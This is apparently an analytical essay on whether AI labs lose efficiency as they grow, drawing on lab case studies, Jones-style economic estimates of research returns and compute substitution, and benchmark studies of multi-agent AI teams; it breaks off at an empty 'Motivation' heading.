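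Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, blames politics more than headcount. Lambert (2026) says in *RSI's human factors* that Meta was right to tear down the old Llama organisation, which "was known for political infighting". An earlier Interconnects post, *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, repeats rumours that the Llama organisation collapsed because researchers pursued their own interests inside a hierarchy. Lambert had also heard, but wasn't sure, that some labs had to pay a top researcher to stop complaining about an idea that didn't make it into the final model.

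These are rumours, but the problem is likely to grow with size, because a lab releases only a few main models a year and only some improvements work well together. If the next model has room for four changes, six teams are disappointed when ten propose one each, and thirty-six when forty do. Members of the rejected teams may then lobby managers or distrust the tests that ruled out their idea. A company with many separate products can give more people a success of their own.

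Meta's rebuilt group still trailed a year after the cuts. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder model 44 points on its index of overall ability, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It did not score the stronger Muse Wonder Full. Lambert nevertheless considers Muse a more fruitful path than Llama. Nobody knows what the old organisation would have produced by then, so the gap doesn't prove that the reorganisation failed. But excess staff can't have been Meta's only serious problem, because Meta still hadn't caught up a year after removing them, despite spending heavily on talent and owning many chips.

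### Chinese labs

Several Chinese labs release models close to the American frontier with far fewer chips and apparently fewer people. Nathan Lambert has long suspected that organisation is part of the reason. According to *Lessons from Nathan Lambert*, he went further on a podcast in August 2026, saying that researchers' skill and the organisation chart could multiply a model's output.

After visiting most of the leading Chinese labs, Lambert described a culture in which researchers are more willing to do dull work and less attached to seeing their own ideas in the final model. Many core contributors are students, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships. Lambert thinks less ego lets an organisation grow slightly larger before people start gaming the system. A reader who works at one of the labs replied that rivalry between Chinese labs is real, and that people may have hidden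 it from a visitor. An outsider would probably find it even harder to see rivalry within a lab.

KrASIA, a technology news site, describes Z.ai as a flat organisation of hundreds of researchers, run like a university laboratory. About 100 work on text and coding and only about ten on images and other media. When they can't agree on a technical choice, the lab sets up two or three groups of two or three people to test the options against each other. This deliberately duplicates work, but it occupies nine people at most and ends with a measured result. Teams label data while they wait for their next training run.

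Z.ai's staff fell by about a fifth in the first half of 2025, and its models then improved. In August 2026 its GLM-5.3 tied for first place among open models. The cuts may not be the reason, because the lab changed its whole strategy at the same time. Z.ai had lost nearly 30% of its customers to DeepSeek's cheap R1 model, by one employee's estimate. In May 2025 its leaders stopped building separate models for different uses and put their resources into one large model, which they trained on 23 trillion tokens (fragments of text). The people who left also may not have been researchers, because Z.ai had a business adapting models for individual customers, which needed more staff for every contract.

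In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Lambert argues that the largest factor is probably the time between finishing a model and releasing it, which he ranks above organisation. He puts this delay at days for Z.ai and months for OpenAI and Anthropic. If an American lab finished a model in May and tested it until August, while a Chinese lab finished an equally good one in August and released it that week, public rankings would show a tie even though the Chinese lab was three months behind.

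He also notes that GLM-5.3 is probably a narrower model than its American rivals and that the main GLM models handle only text. A small lab may look more efficient partly because it leaves out work that a larger company's customers expect.

Small labs also benefit from methods that others have worked out. Lambert cites his own work on Tülu 3, a project at the Allen Institute for AI that turned existing base models into more capable assistants. It had more than 20 authors, ran from mid-July to November 2024 and used between 100 and 600 chips at a time. He estimated that two to four focused engineers could apply the same methods afterwards. They would look five to ten times as productive per person, but only because the first team had already run the failed experiments and published what worked (Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*).

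A shortage of chips could also raise measured productivity, because a lab that can run few experiments tries only its best ideas, as small firms do in Cohen and Klepper's theory.

### DeepSeek's decision to grow

DeepSeek is probably the lab people cite most often as proof that small teams can compete. According to *DeepSeek Before V4*, before the lab released V4 in April 2026, its research team had a little over 100 people and only two levels, the founder Liang Wenfeng and everyone else. Liang attended every team's meetings, and most weekly meetings were open to other teams. He therefore heard from researchers directly, which limits the loss of information that Williamson expected in a hierarchy.

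The arrangement works only if Liang has time to attend every team's meetings. If 100 researchers work in teams of ten and each team meets for an hour a week, he spends ten hours a week in meetings. With 1,000 researchers, he would need 100 hours a week. Somewhere between those sizes, he would have to skip meetings or rely on deputies, and DeepSeek would gain a third level of hierarchy.

In June 2026 DeepSeek announced that it would at least double every department, as Liu reported in *China’s DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI* (2026). It had just completed its first major funding round, worth 50 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Plans Major Hiring Spree After $7.4 Billion Funding Round* (2026). The timing suggests money had been one of the limits on its size. Liang evidently expects the extra people to add more than they cost, even if output per researcher falls.

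The Hoover Institution's figures show that DeepSeek kept its early contributors. Its pool of authors grew by 60% in a year, while a key team of 31 people who had contributed to all seven papers stayed the same size. A researcher who joined after the first paper can never qualify for this group, however important they become. The figures are therefore weak evidence for small core teams, because they don't show that managers limited the number of people who make the main decisions.

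The authorship counts also far exceed the reported size of the research team. Papers can list engineers, interns and people who have since left, so 356 authors needn't mean 356 researchers working at the same time. Dividing DeepSeek's results by the team size instead of the author count gives an output per head more than three times as high.

### The labs with thousands of staff

Very large organisations still made the highest-scoring models of late 2026, whatever they lose through size. On the Artificial Analysis index in November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 came first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third.

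Large AI labs also have far more computing power than small ones. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, cites an investor's count of $637 billion in computing commitments by Anthropic, or about $120 million per employee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total closer to $800 billion. Some of those chips will serve customers rather than run experiments, but a researcher at Anthropic can plausibly run experiments that a small lab couldn't.

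Fried also reports that Anthropic had revenue of $6.6 million per employee, only slightly less than the chip maker Nvidia. Growth has therefore not made Anthropic commercially sluggish, but revenue per employee is almost useless as a measure of research. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times what it had been a year earlier because customers found more uses for models that were good enough to pay for, not because researchers had become that much more inventive. Most of the cost of serving those models is for chips, which don't add to the number of employees.

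Anthropic could afford many more people than it has. Mowshowitz notes that it had $131 billion in hand after raising $141 billion. Assuming each employee costs $1 million a year, its entire staff would cost $5.3 billion a year. It may not have hired more because its managers think further hiring would disrupt the company, because there are too few good candidates, or because there are too few chips for new researchers to use. Only the first of these is a diseconomy of scale.

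The listing could change how the company works, since firms in Bernstein's study produced less-cited patents after going public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual protection against shareholder pressure. A special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust chooses the majority of the board. The chief executive therefore has less reason to favour projects that are unlikely to fail just to keep the job. However, Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in the prospectus that morale could fall and people could leave if employees came to feel that it wasn't living up to its values. Anthropic relies on its employees' belief in its mission, so it has to maintain that belief among 5,300 people, most of whom joined recently.

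### Departures without collapse

Google provides some evidence against the idea that a few exceptional people produce most of a lab's results. If they did, losing them should cripple the lab, however many others stayed. After Jeff Dean, Noam Shazeer and other key employees left, many observers expected Google's models to fall behind, and Lambert admits he was tempted to agree. But in October 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, when it was available only to selected users.

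OpenAI has stayed near the top despite what Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls a steady exodus of its biggest names. Large organisations may cope better with departures because several people understand each part of the work. This overlap looks inefficient, since six people who know how a training system works cost more than one, but the lab can lose any one of them without stopping the next run.

Lambert offers Elon Musk's lab xAI as a counterexample. He thinks repeated waves of departures without a plan can leave an organisation unable to make progress. Meta also replaced many people, and he thinks it was right to. For him, the two cases differ in whether managers had a clear idea of what should replace the old arrangement, which is easier to recognise once the results are known. A lab can't get the benefits of a small team just by driving people out, because those who stay lose colleagues who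 knew why earlier decisions were made.

A lab can also release a strong model well after the people who did the groundwork have left. If Dean and Shazeer's contributions took a year to reach a released model, Gemini 4 may include more of their work than you would expect from its release date. The 2027 rankings will be a better test.

### Why these cases can't isolate size

These labs all differ in more than their number of researchers. Anthropic has more staff than Z.ai, but it also has more compute, different customers, and longer testing before each release. Meta changed its leaders, researchers and technical direction within a few months of cutting jobs. Better evidence comes from statistical estimates that try to separate what researchers add from what compute adds.

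Success also causes growth, as it may have done in British university departments. DeepSeek, for example, made well-known models, raised money and then began to hire. The biggest labs could therefore have the best models even if each new employee makes them slightly less efficient.

There is no sensible way to turn a benchmark score into output per researcher either. If ten people adjust someone else's open model and it scores 40, they have 4 points each, while Anthropic's 65 points come to about 0.012 for each of its 5,300 employees. The ten people appear more than 300 times as productive, but nearly all of their score came from the people who trained the original model. A fairer measure would count only the improvement each lab made, but gains near the top of a benchmark may be much harder than gains lower down.

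### Small cores inside large companies

Distinguishing small teams from small companies resolves much of the disagreement. *Managing frontier model training organizations* advises labs to keep the core language-modelling team small, ideally in one room, as the company grows. Lambert, who wrote it, drew on private conversations with leaders of frontier labs, so the advice reflects experience, but readers can't check what those leaders said.

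He thinks a lab probably can't expand the group that makes the final decisions about a model's architecture and data, because these choices affect each other. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, makes the problem worse because a lab does only a few big runs a year, and every improvement has to be ready and compatible in time for one of them. A lab can easily add people where the work is separate, such as in acquiring data, writing tests and developing products. Separate groups can also do long-term research, away from the pressure of the next release.

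Suppose a core team of 20 can examine 100 proposed changes before the next big run. If the surrounding groups propose 80, the team can examine them all. If the lab triples those groups and they propose 240, the team can still examine only 100. The added researchers may be as productive as the original ones, but most of their proposals never reach the model. Hiring them still helps if the best 100 of the 240 proposals are better than the original 80 and someone can pick them out without much work.

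In a lab that works this way, company size is a poor guide to how many people share the central decisions. A company of 5,000 with a disciplined core of 30 could have fewer coordination problems than a company of 300 in which everyone has a say. Lambert warns that managers can undermine this by forcing individual contributions into the final product, or by letting other teams push their way into the company's main goal. Those pressures probably increase with size, because more people want a part in the same model.

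A small company has to buy much of the support that surrounds such a core, or do without it. AI agents may be making that easier. Mirendil is a start-up whose founders left Anthropic in December 2025. Its chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, told Fortune that it built its first model with "one researcher doing the job of an entire pre-training team", and that such a team usually has hundreds of people. Lichtenberg reported in *An ex–Anthropic researcher wants to democratize recursive self-improvement to help advance science* (2026) that the work took 3.5 months and less than $10 million of compute, and that agents wrote over 99% of the code.

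Neyshabur has an interest in the comparison, since Mirendil's pitch is that AI can do AI research. Building a model from scratch is also a different job from building one that beats every competitor, and a lone researcher in 2026 can draw on years of published methods. But if one person with agents can do work that used to require hundreds of people, one traditional advantage of large labs is weaker, because a start-up can attempt that work without first building up the managers, meetings and specialists that a team of that size would need.

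## Estimates of what more researchers and more compute add

Economists usually estimate what extra researchers add by comparing how quickly a technology improved with how much research went into it. Most of these estimates are based on an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Economists usually apply it to a whole field or economy, so the losses they find include duplication between rival firms as well as problems within individual organisations.

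### Jones's equation

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of fitting the equation to data. It can be written as

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

- A is the level of technology, for example how much a chess program achieves with a given amount of computing.
- I is the research input, such as the number of researchers.
- λ is the parallelisation exponent.
- β determines how much harder further progress becomes as A rises. If β is above 0, ideas get harder to find.
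- θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Suppose λ is 0.7, β is 0.5, and a lab doubles its research staff at once. Its methods haven't changed yet, so their rate of improvement rises by 62%. Once A has doubled, improvements are harder to find, and the rate is only 15% above its original level. Someone who measured the change only then might conclude that the new researchers had added very little, although the rate is still 62% higher than the original staff would achieve at the same level of A.

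### Why λ is hard to separate from harder ideas

If research input (I) and technology (A) both grow at steady rates, Jones's equation implies that λ times the growth rate of I equals β times the growth rate of A. We can therefore use the two growth rates to calculate the ratio λ ÷ β, but not λ or β separately. Economists call this ratio r, the returns to research effort.

The best-known application is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In their data, American productivity, meaning the output the economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research input grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.7 fits these growth rates, but so does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.8. Under the first pair, researchers never get in each other's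 way and ideas rapidly get harder to find, while under the second, crowding explains much more of the gap between the two growth rates.

Bloom and his co-authors' main estimate of β is about 3.1, which gives an r of 0.32 if λ is 1, as they assumed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes a λ of 0.75 from the same paper, also as an assumption, and combines it with a β of 2.4, which gives almost the same r.

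Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate λ and β separately from Bloom's data. Research input and productivity rose together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for this purpose. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, so the data are consistent with values from slightly below 0 to almost 3. That range includes 0, which would mean that the amount of research had no effect on productivity, though few economists believe this.

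A sudden change in research effort would be more informative. If a lab doubled its staff in a month, its methods would barely change in that time, so most of the change in its rate of progress would reflect λ. But newcomers need training and many results take a year to appear, which makes the comparison less clear.

The count of researchers is also uncertain. Bloom and his co-authors estimated it by dividing investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. If a growing field recruits its most able people first, its effective research input grows more slowly than this estimate. Erdil and colleagues note that the choice between a narrow and a broad count matters most in young fields. For example, the number of people working on leading chess programs may grow far faster than the number working on game-playing programs in general.

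### Stepping on toes

Because individual estimates vary so much, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled published results on how the production of new knowledge changes with research inputs. Erdil and colleagues summarise the result as fairly strong diminishing returns, so λ is well below 1. In a companion analysis from 2018, Sequeira and Neves found that progress gets only slightly harder as knowledge accumulates.

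Bloom and his co-authors assume nearly the opposite, that λ is 1 and all the slowdown comes from ideas getting harder to find. The pooled result is some evidence that crowding is real, but averaging many studies can preserve errors they share. If researchers measure research input poorly, for example by counting patents in a period when patent law changed, progress will seem to respond weakly to it and λ will look too low.

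### Estimates for software

Software is a closer comparison for AI research than economy-wide productivity. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports an r of 0.83 for Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, with a standard error of 0.15. Estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving, but each relied on a single average rate of progress and a count of authors. None was clearly different from 1.

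These are estimates of r, but a lab racing competitors to release a model next year also needs to know λ, which affects how soon extra research input improves its technology. Suppose r is 0.83 and a growing lab permanently doubles its research input compared with its previous plan. According to Jones's equation, its technology will eventually be 1.78 times as good as planned, whatever λ is. The rate of progress doubles at first if λ is 1 but rises by only 32% if λ is 0.4, in which case the lab takes roughly two and a half times as long to approach the same eventual gain.

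The Stockfish figure doesn't directly measure the effect of adding staff either, because Epoch AI measured research input by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. Each test uses computing time as well as an idea. If the number of developers doubled but the computing available for testing did not, progress might rise by less than the estimate implies.

For example, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes an r of 1.25 from earlier software estimates and sets λ to 0.4, which makes β 0.32. A λ of 0.8 and a β of 0.64 would also fit those estimates. One of the model's calculations uses a λ of 0.14 instead.

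### The exchange over AI labs

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, used a λ of 0.7 in his 2023 model of how quickly AI might improve as it took over research. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research later used the same value in a rough calculation about AI labs. He guessed that the number of people working on language models had been tripling each year, but that falling average ability made this equivalent to a doubling. With a λ of 0.7, a doubling has the same effect as making the existing staff work 1.6 times as fast.

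Davidson replied that he would now use about 0.4, though he acknowledged there was little evidence to settle the question. He added that Tamay Besiroglu, one of Erdil's co-authors, thought some evidence supported values as low as 0.2.

Greenblatt found this implausible. With a λ of 0.4, 1,000 average researchers at OpenAI would achieve only as much as one average researcher working 16 times as fast, and with a λ of 0.2, one working 4 times as fast. He thought it just about possible that OpenAI's single best researcher, sped up 16 times, could compete with the whole company, but the formula is about an average researcher. He did find it reasonable that 1,000 researchers might achieve as much as 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which a λ of 0.4 also implies. His own median estimate of λ was about 0.55 for the changes in size that labs are likely to make.

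| Source | λ | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and co-authors | 1, or 0.75 as an alternative | Assumption |
| Erdil and colleagues | 1.33, standard error 0.82 | Fit to American productivity |
| *GATE* | 0.4 | Default value in a model |
| Davidson, takeoff model | 0.7 | Assumption in a forecast |
| Davidson, later | About 0.4 | Judgement |
| Greenblatt | About 0.55 near a lab's current size | Judgement |

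Greenblatt and Davidson may disagree partly because they mean different things by λ. Greenblatt suspected that he was comparing extra people with faster people, whereas Davidson's lower figure also reflected a shortage of compute. Greenblatt had estimated, partly from informal polls, that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work 2.5 times more slowly. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, this implies an exponent of 0.4 on compute, and he gave labour the remaining 0.6.

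If λ is 0.7 for labour alone, doubling the staff but not the compute of a lab with these exponents speeds up progress by a factor of 2^(0.7 × 0.6), or 1.34. A λ of 0.4 applied directly to headcount gives 1.32. So both values could describe the same lab, with 0.7 counting only the losses from working in parallel and 0.4 also counting the effect of sharing the same chips among more people.

### The first hire and the thousandth

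Greenblatt's objection is strongest if λ is the same at every size, but λ could change as a lab grows. The second person in a lab can do work that the founder can't, such as running the computers, while the thousandth may join a team where several people already do similar work.

Suppose the exponent λ is 0.9 while a lab grows from one researcher to 100, and 0.4 from then on. The lab of 100 works 63 times as fast as one researcher, and growing to 1,000 multiplies that speed by 2.5, to 158 times. Applying 0.4 to the whole range would give only 16 times. Fitting a single exponent to the lab's whole history would give 0.73, which would overestimate the benefit of the next expansion.

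Amdahl's law implies a similar decline. If a fifth of a project has to be done in sequence, the local value of λ, meaning the percentage gain in speed from 1% more people, is 0.8 with one person, 0.29 with ten and 0.04 with a hundred. A lab with many separate projects avoids much of this decline. A new research direction can also give newcomers useful work that didn't exist before, so λ could rise as well as fall.

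A lab deciding whether to grow from 1,000 researchers to 1,100 only needs to know the value of λ at about that size. Adding 10% more staff would raise effective effort by 3.9% if λ is 0.4, 5.4% if it is 0.55 and 6.9% if it is 0.7. These gains differ by less than the absurd results for a lone researcher would suggest, but the difference could still determine whether the extra staff are worth their salaries.

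### Adding researchers without adding chips

Economists describe how well researchers can replace compute with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is constant, research effort is

E = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here L is research labour, C is experiment compute, and a is the weight on labour. Both inputs start at 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes L^a × C^(1−a), the Cobb-Douglas form. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result, and when σ is above 1, a lab with plenty of one input can manage with little of the other.

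The following figures assume equal weights on labour and compute, a fixed supply of chips and no coordination losses.

| Research staff | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 times | 1.41 times | 1.46 times |
| 10 times | 1.82 times | 3.16 times | 4.33 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |

Doubling a lab's staff raises effort by between 33% and 46% in all three cases, so σ makes little difference. With a hundred times the staff, σ matters far more. If σ is 0.5, effort can never more than double, however many researchers join, because they run out of ways to learn more from the same experiments, whereas there is no such limit if σ is 2.

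Losses from working in parallel reduce these gains further. With a λ of 0.7, doubling the staff provides only 1.62 times the labour, so effort rises by 24% if σ is 0.5. If the lab also doubles its experiment compute, effort rises by about 80% for all three values of σ. Much of the fall in output per researcher at a growing lab could therefore come from a shortage of chips.

A third input, the researchers' own speed, avoids some of these losses. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic reported for one of its models. In one interpretation, the gain would be as valuable as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, quotes a model by Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 ×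 compute^0.45. In that model, with compute fixed, making researchers four times as fast would speed up progress 2.1 times, while hiring four times as many would speed it up only 1.7 times if λ is 0.7.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast increase the overall pace of AI progress by only 15% to 20%. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, experiments also need compute, and better algorithms are only one source of progress.

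### What past growth can't separate

Staff and compute grew together at AI labs, which creates the same statistical problem as in Bloom's data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses Jones's equation with experiment compute as the only input, and an appendix adds human researchers through the Cobb-Douglas form. If staff and compute grow at similar rates, both versions give the same forecast, so past growth can't show which one is right.

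Greenblatt's guesses imply that compute grew fourfold a year and effective labour 1.6-fold. With his exponents of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour, compute accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in research input. It contributed more despite its smaller exponent because it grew much faster. This calculation depends entirely on the guessed exponents, but it shows why fast progress at a lab that is hiring isn't good evidence that the new staff caused it.

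The same problem arises when AI provides the extra labour. According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that more productive researchers would have given Anthropic a reason to buy more research compute, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share to below half. But compute bought in response to better AI is partly a consequence of that AI, so AI's share depends on whether it covers only AI's direct effect or also the effect of the extra compute.

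### What the labs' budgets suggest about σ

The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices labs make. If computing becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a lab that spends its money efficiently will use more compute per researcher. How much more depends on how well compute can replace people:

log(compute ÷ researchers) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

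Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek, covering different parts of 2014 to 2024. When they measured research compute as a total number of operations, they estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.68 after allowing for guesses in the data. By this estimate, researchers and compute are good substitutes, and a lab would use six times as much compute per researcher if wages doubled relative to the price of compute.

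They then measured compute as the number of experiments a lab could run at nearly the size of its largest models. This gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.30 after allowing for the guesses. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is compatible with 0, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more of these large experiments.

The results differ because each operation became cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. Davidson explained the two results in terms of budgets. Labs spent a larger share of their money on compute as those experiments became more expensive, which is what we would expect if people and large experiments are hard to substitute for each other. If people and raw computing power were hard to substitute for each other, cheaper chips should have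 led labs to spend a larger share on people instead.

Which version is better depends on whether small experiments lose their value as the best models grow. Testing a change on a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, costs very little today. If the result still holds for the largest models, cheaper computing has helped researchers a great deal. Otherwise, they have to run expensive tests however cheap each operation becomes. Davidson suggested that an experiment's value might depend on both its absolute size and its size relative to the best models, in which case neither version is quite right.

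Whitfill and Wu preferred the version with large experiments, but only moderately, because the data have serious gaps. They knew the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every lab and year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab could run never changed. The estimate near 0 therefore depends on changes in headcounts and prices, and the headcounts include sales and operations staff.

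The method also requires labs to spend efficiently. OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, according to figures Whitfill cited from The Information. If σ were 1 and OpenAI could buy as much of each as it wanted, labour's exponent would equal its 41% share of this spending. One reader guessed that Anthropic would gain 50% more output from doubling its researchers but only 18% from doubling its chips. An efficient lab with those returns would spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on compute, but the reader thought Anthropic spent far less on researchers.

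That guess may be wrong, and salaries leave out the shares that make up much of researchers' pay. But the reader also suggested that the main burden of hiring might be the time it takes to train and manage newcomers. If so, a lab's budget understates that burden, and the lab may hire slowly even though each researcher is very valuable.

### What researchers themselves expect

The five researchers Forethought interviewed in March 2024 gave numerical estimates for the hypothetical lab of fast-thinking digital copies, which had 900 times the usual mental labour. They assumed compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate.

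| Researcher | How much faster AI would progress | Gain to a project from better use of people and chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 20% |
| 2 | 3.3 times | About as much as from eliminating bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 10 to 100 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | Little |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 5% |

Forethought summarised the range of speed-ups in progress as 2 to 20 times. If 900 times the labour produces a speed-up in that range, the exponent on labour is between 0.10 and 0.44. These exponents reflect both coordination losses and the shortage of compute, and do not distinguish faster thinking from extra copies. They also understate labour's effect on algorithms, because some of the progress in the comparison would have come from larger training runs anyway.

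One interviewee thought extra compute mattered because experiments were already waiting in a queue. Others hoped that abundant labour would get more out of each experiment through better design, fewer subtle bugs and earlier stopping. Smaller experiments should benefit most, because their code often takes longer to write than to run. But one interviewee warned that some techniques work only in large models. Training with human feedback, for example, might help GPT-3 but not GPT-2.

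They disagreed most about organisation. The third researcher expected huge gains from better use of people and chips, though the top of their range for these gains is higher than their estimate for the entire scenario. An interviewee who expected large gains from better organisation blamed teams that do work of doubtful value and executives who slow the flow of information. But this person suspected that most progress came from exceptional experiments that labs would run despite these problems. If that is right, a large lab could waste a lot of people's time without slowing its progress much.

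Another interviewee worried that extra researchers might slow a project down by creating work for each other, such as code review. The interviewers spoke to five people they knew professionally, which isn't enough to show how common this problem is. The interviewees also gave their estimates before labs had much experience with AI agents. But the estimates are a useful check on the economic models, because the interviewees had run the kind of experiments in question.

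### Better methods and the compute needed to find them

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

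These statements are consistent because labs use compute both to train models and, separately, to find out how to train them. Suppose a lab spends 9 × 10^26 operations on experiments and discovers an algorithm that makes a training run of 10^26 operations as effective as one of 10^27 used to be. The released model is better because of the algorithm, but the lab used nine times as much compute to find the algorithm as to train the model. Kaplan's account is therefore evidence against the idea that labs improve their models mainly by making training runs larger. It does not show how much of the algorithmic progress came from researchers and how much from experiment compute.

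The size of an algorithmic improvement can depend on compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a model design that uses compute 1.1 times as efficiently in a training run of 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficiently in one of 10^25. A lab that tests the design only in small runs might reject it. If the lab tested it in the larger run, it would record a fourfold improvement, but its researchers could get most of that gain only because they had enough chips.

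If economists then compared the lab's progress with its headcount, they would credit researchers with some of the gains from compute. Davidson expects this error to be small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do, because the size of their training runs changes little in that time. He wants companies to publish the figures outsiders would need to check this.

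## Tests of teams of AI agents

Staff and compute grew together at AI labs, so the labs' records can't show what each contributed. With AI agents, an experimenter can change only the number of workers, by giving the same task to one copy of a model or to twenty.

Teams of agents are hard to compare fairly with single agents. Four agents usually read and write far more text than one, so a team may win only because it used more compute. A lab with a fixed number of chips needs to know whether four agents with a quarter of the compute each would do better than one agent with all of it.

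### One agent compared with several

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to give lone agents and whole teams the same total computation by allowing a lone agent more steps than each team member. They tested nine models on six sets of tasks, with teams of up to four agents. Depending on the team's design, members worked separately, debated with each other, took orders from a coordinator, or had a coordinator and also communicated directly with each other.

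On average, teams did 0.3% worse than one agent, but the results varied widely. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for one agent, because one member could read regulatory filings while another searched the news. In Minecraft tasks that required making objects in a set order, every kind of team did worse than one agent. Teams whose agents worked separately succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 57% for one agent.

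One of the Minecraft tasks was to make a stone wall. A lone agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and made the wall. In a coordinated team of three, only the third agent did useful work. The first was sent to find the recipe and the second to check the stock, although the lookup was instant and every agent could see the stock.

Teams also tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. They did 2% to 15% worse at fixing real software bugs. Kim and colleagues also report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as one agent for the same performance, so the budgets may not have been as equal as intended. If they weren't, the average result overstates how well teams do on equal budgets.

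In *Do More Agents Help?*, Tao Lin (2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a matched single agent on ten benchmarks. Five scored 2.6 to 11.3 points lower than the single agent and cost more, while the sixth scored too close to it to tell which was better. All the systems used GPT-4.1, a model far weaker than those of late 2026.

Even with stronger models, it is still doubtful that teams are worthwhile. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on building 50 web applications, either as a single agent or as a team whose lead agent could delegate to five others at a time. Only Sol at medium effort gained significantly from a team. It passed 84.9% of the tests with a team and 77.6% alone, but the team raised the cost per application from $1.22 to $3.07. A single Sol agent at maximum effort passed 89% for $4.82 per application, though it took three times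 as long as the medium-effort team.

Teams can still be worth paying for if speed matters. At maximum effort, Sol's team finished 1.4 times as fast as one agent and cost 1.8 times as much. But Opus's team took 2.3 times as long as one agent and cost $122 instead of $24, because its lead agent sent out builders and testers in successive waves. Vals AI ran each arrangement only once, so small differences in these figures may be due to chance.

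The most favourable results come from Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. They gave agents unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, and compared teams that shared their findings with the best result from the same number of independent agents. Five communicating agents completed 8.0% of the games, while five independent ones completed 2.2%. Matching the team would have taken 33 independent agents.

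A single agent completed fewer than 1% of the games, and a team of five did more than eight times as well, which suggests a parallelisation exponent, λ, above 1. However, all the team's complete solutions came from four of the 25 games, and the team wrote nearly twice as much text as five independent agents. With budgets of up to about 400,000 output tokens per agent, the independent agents did better than the team.

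The size of the budget may explain part of the conflict between these results. If four agents split a small budget, they use much of it telling each other what they are doing. With a larger budget, a discovery by one agent can save the others a lot of work. Park and colleagues also found that teams needed a reliable way to tell whether a new result was better. On command-line tasks that lacked such a check, two communicating agents did no better than two separate attempts.

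| Study | Team | What stayed the same | Result for teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Up to 4 agents | Maximum total steps | 70% worse to 81% better, average 0.3% worse |
| Vals AI | A lead and up to 5 others at once | Task and tools, but not spending | 0.3 points worse to 7.3 points better, at 1.8 to 5.1 times the cost |
| Park and colleagues, puzzle games | 3 or 5 agents | Allowance per agent | 3.3 to 3.6 times the success rate of independent agents |

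### Motivation

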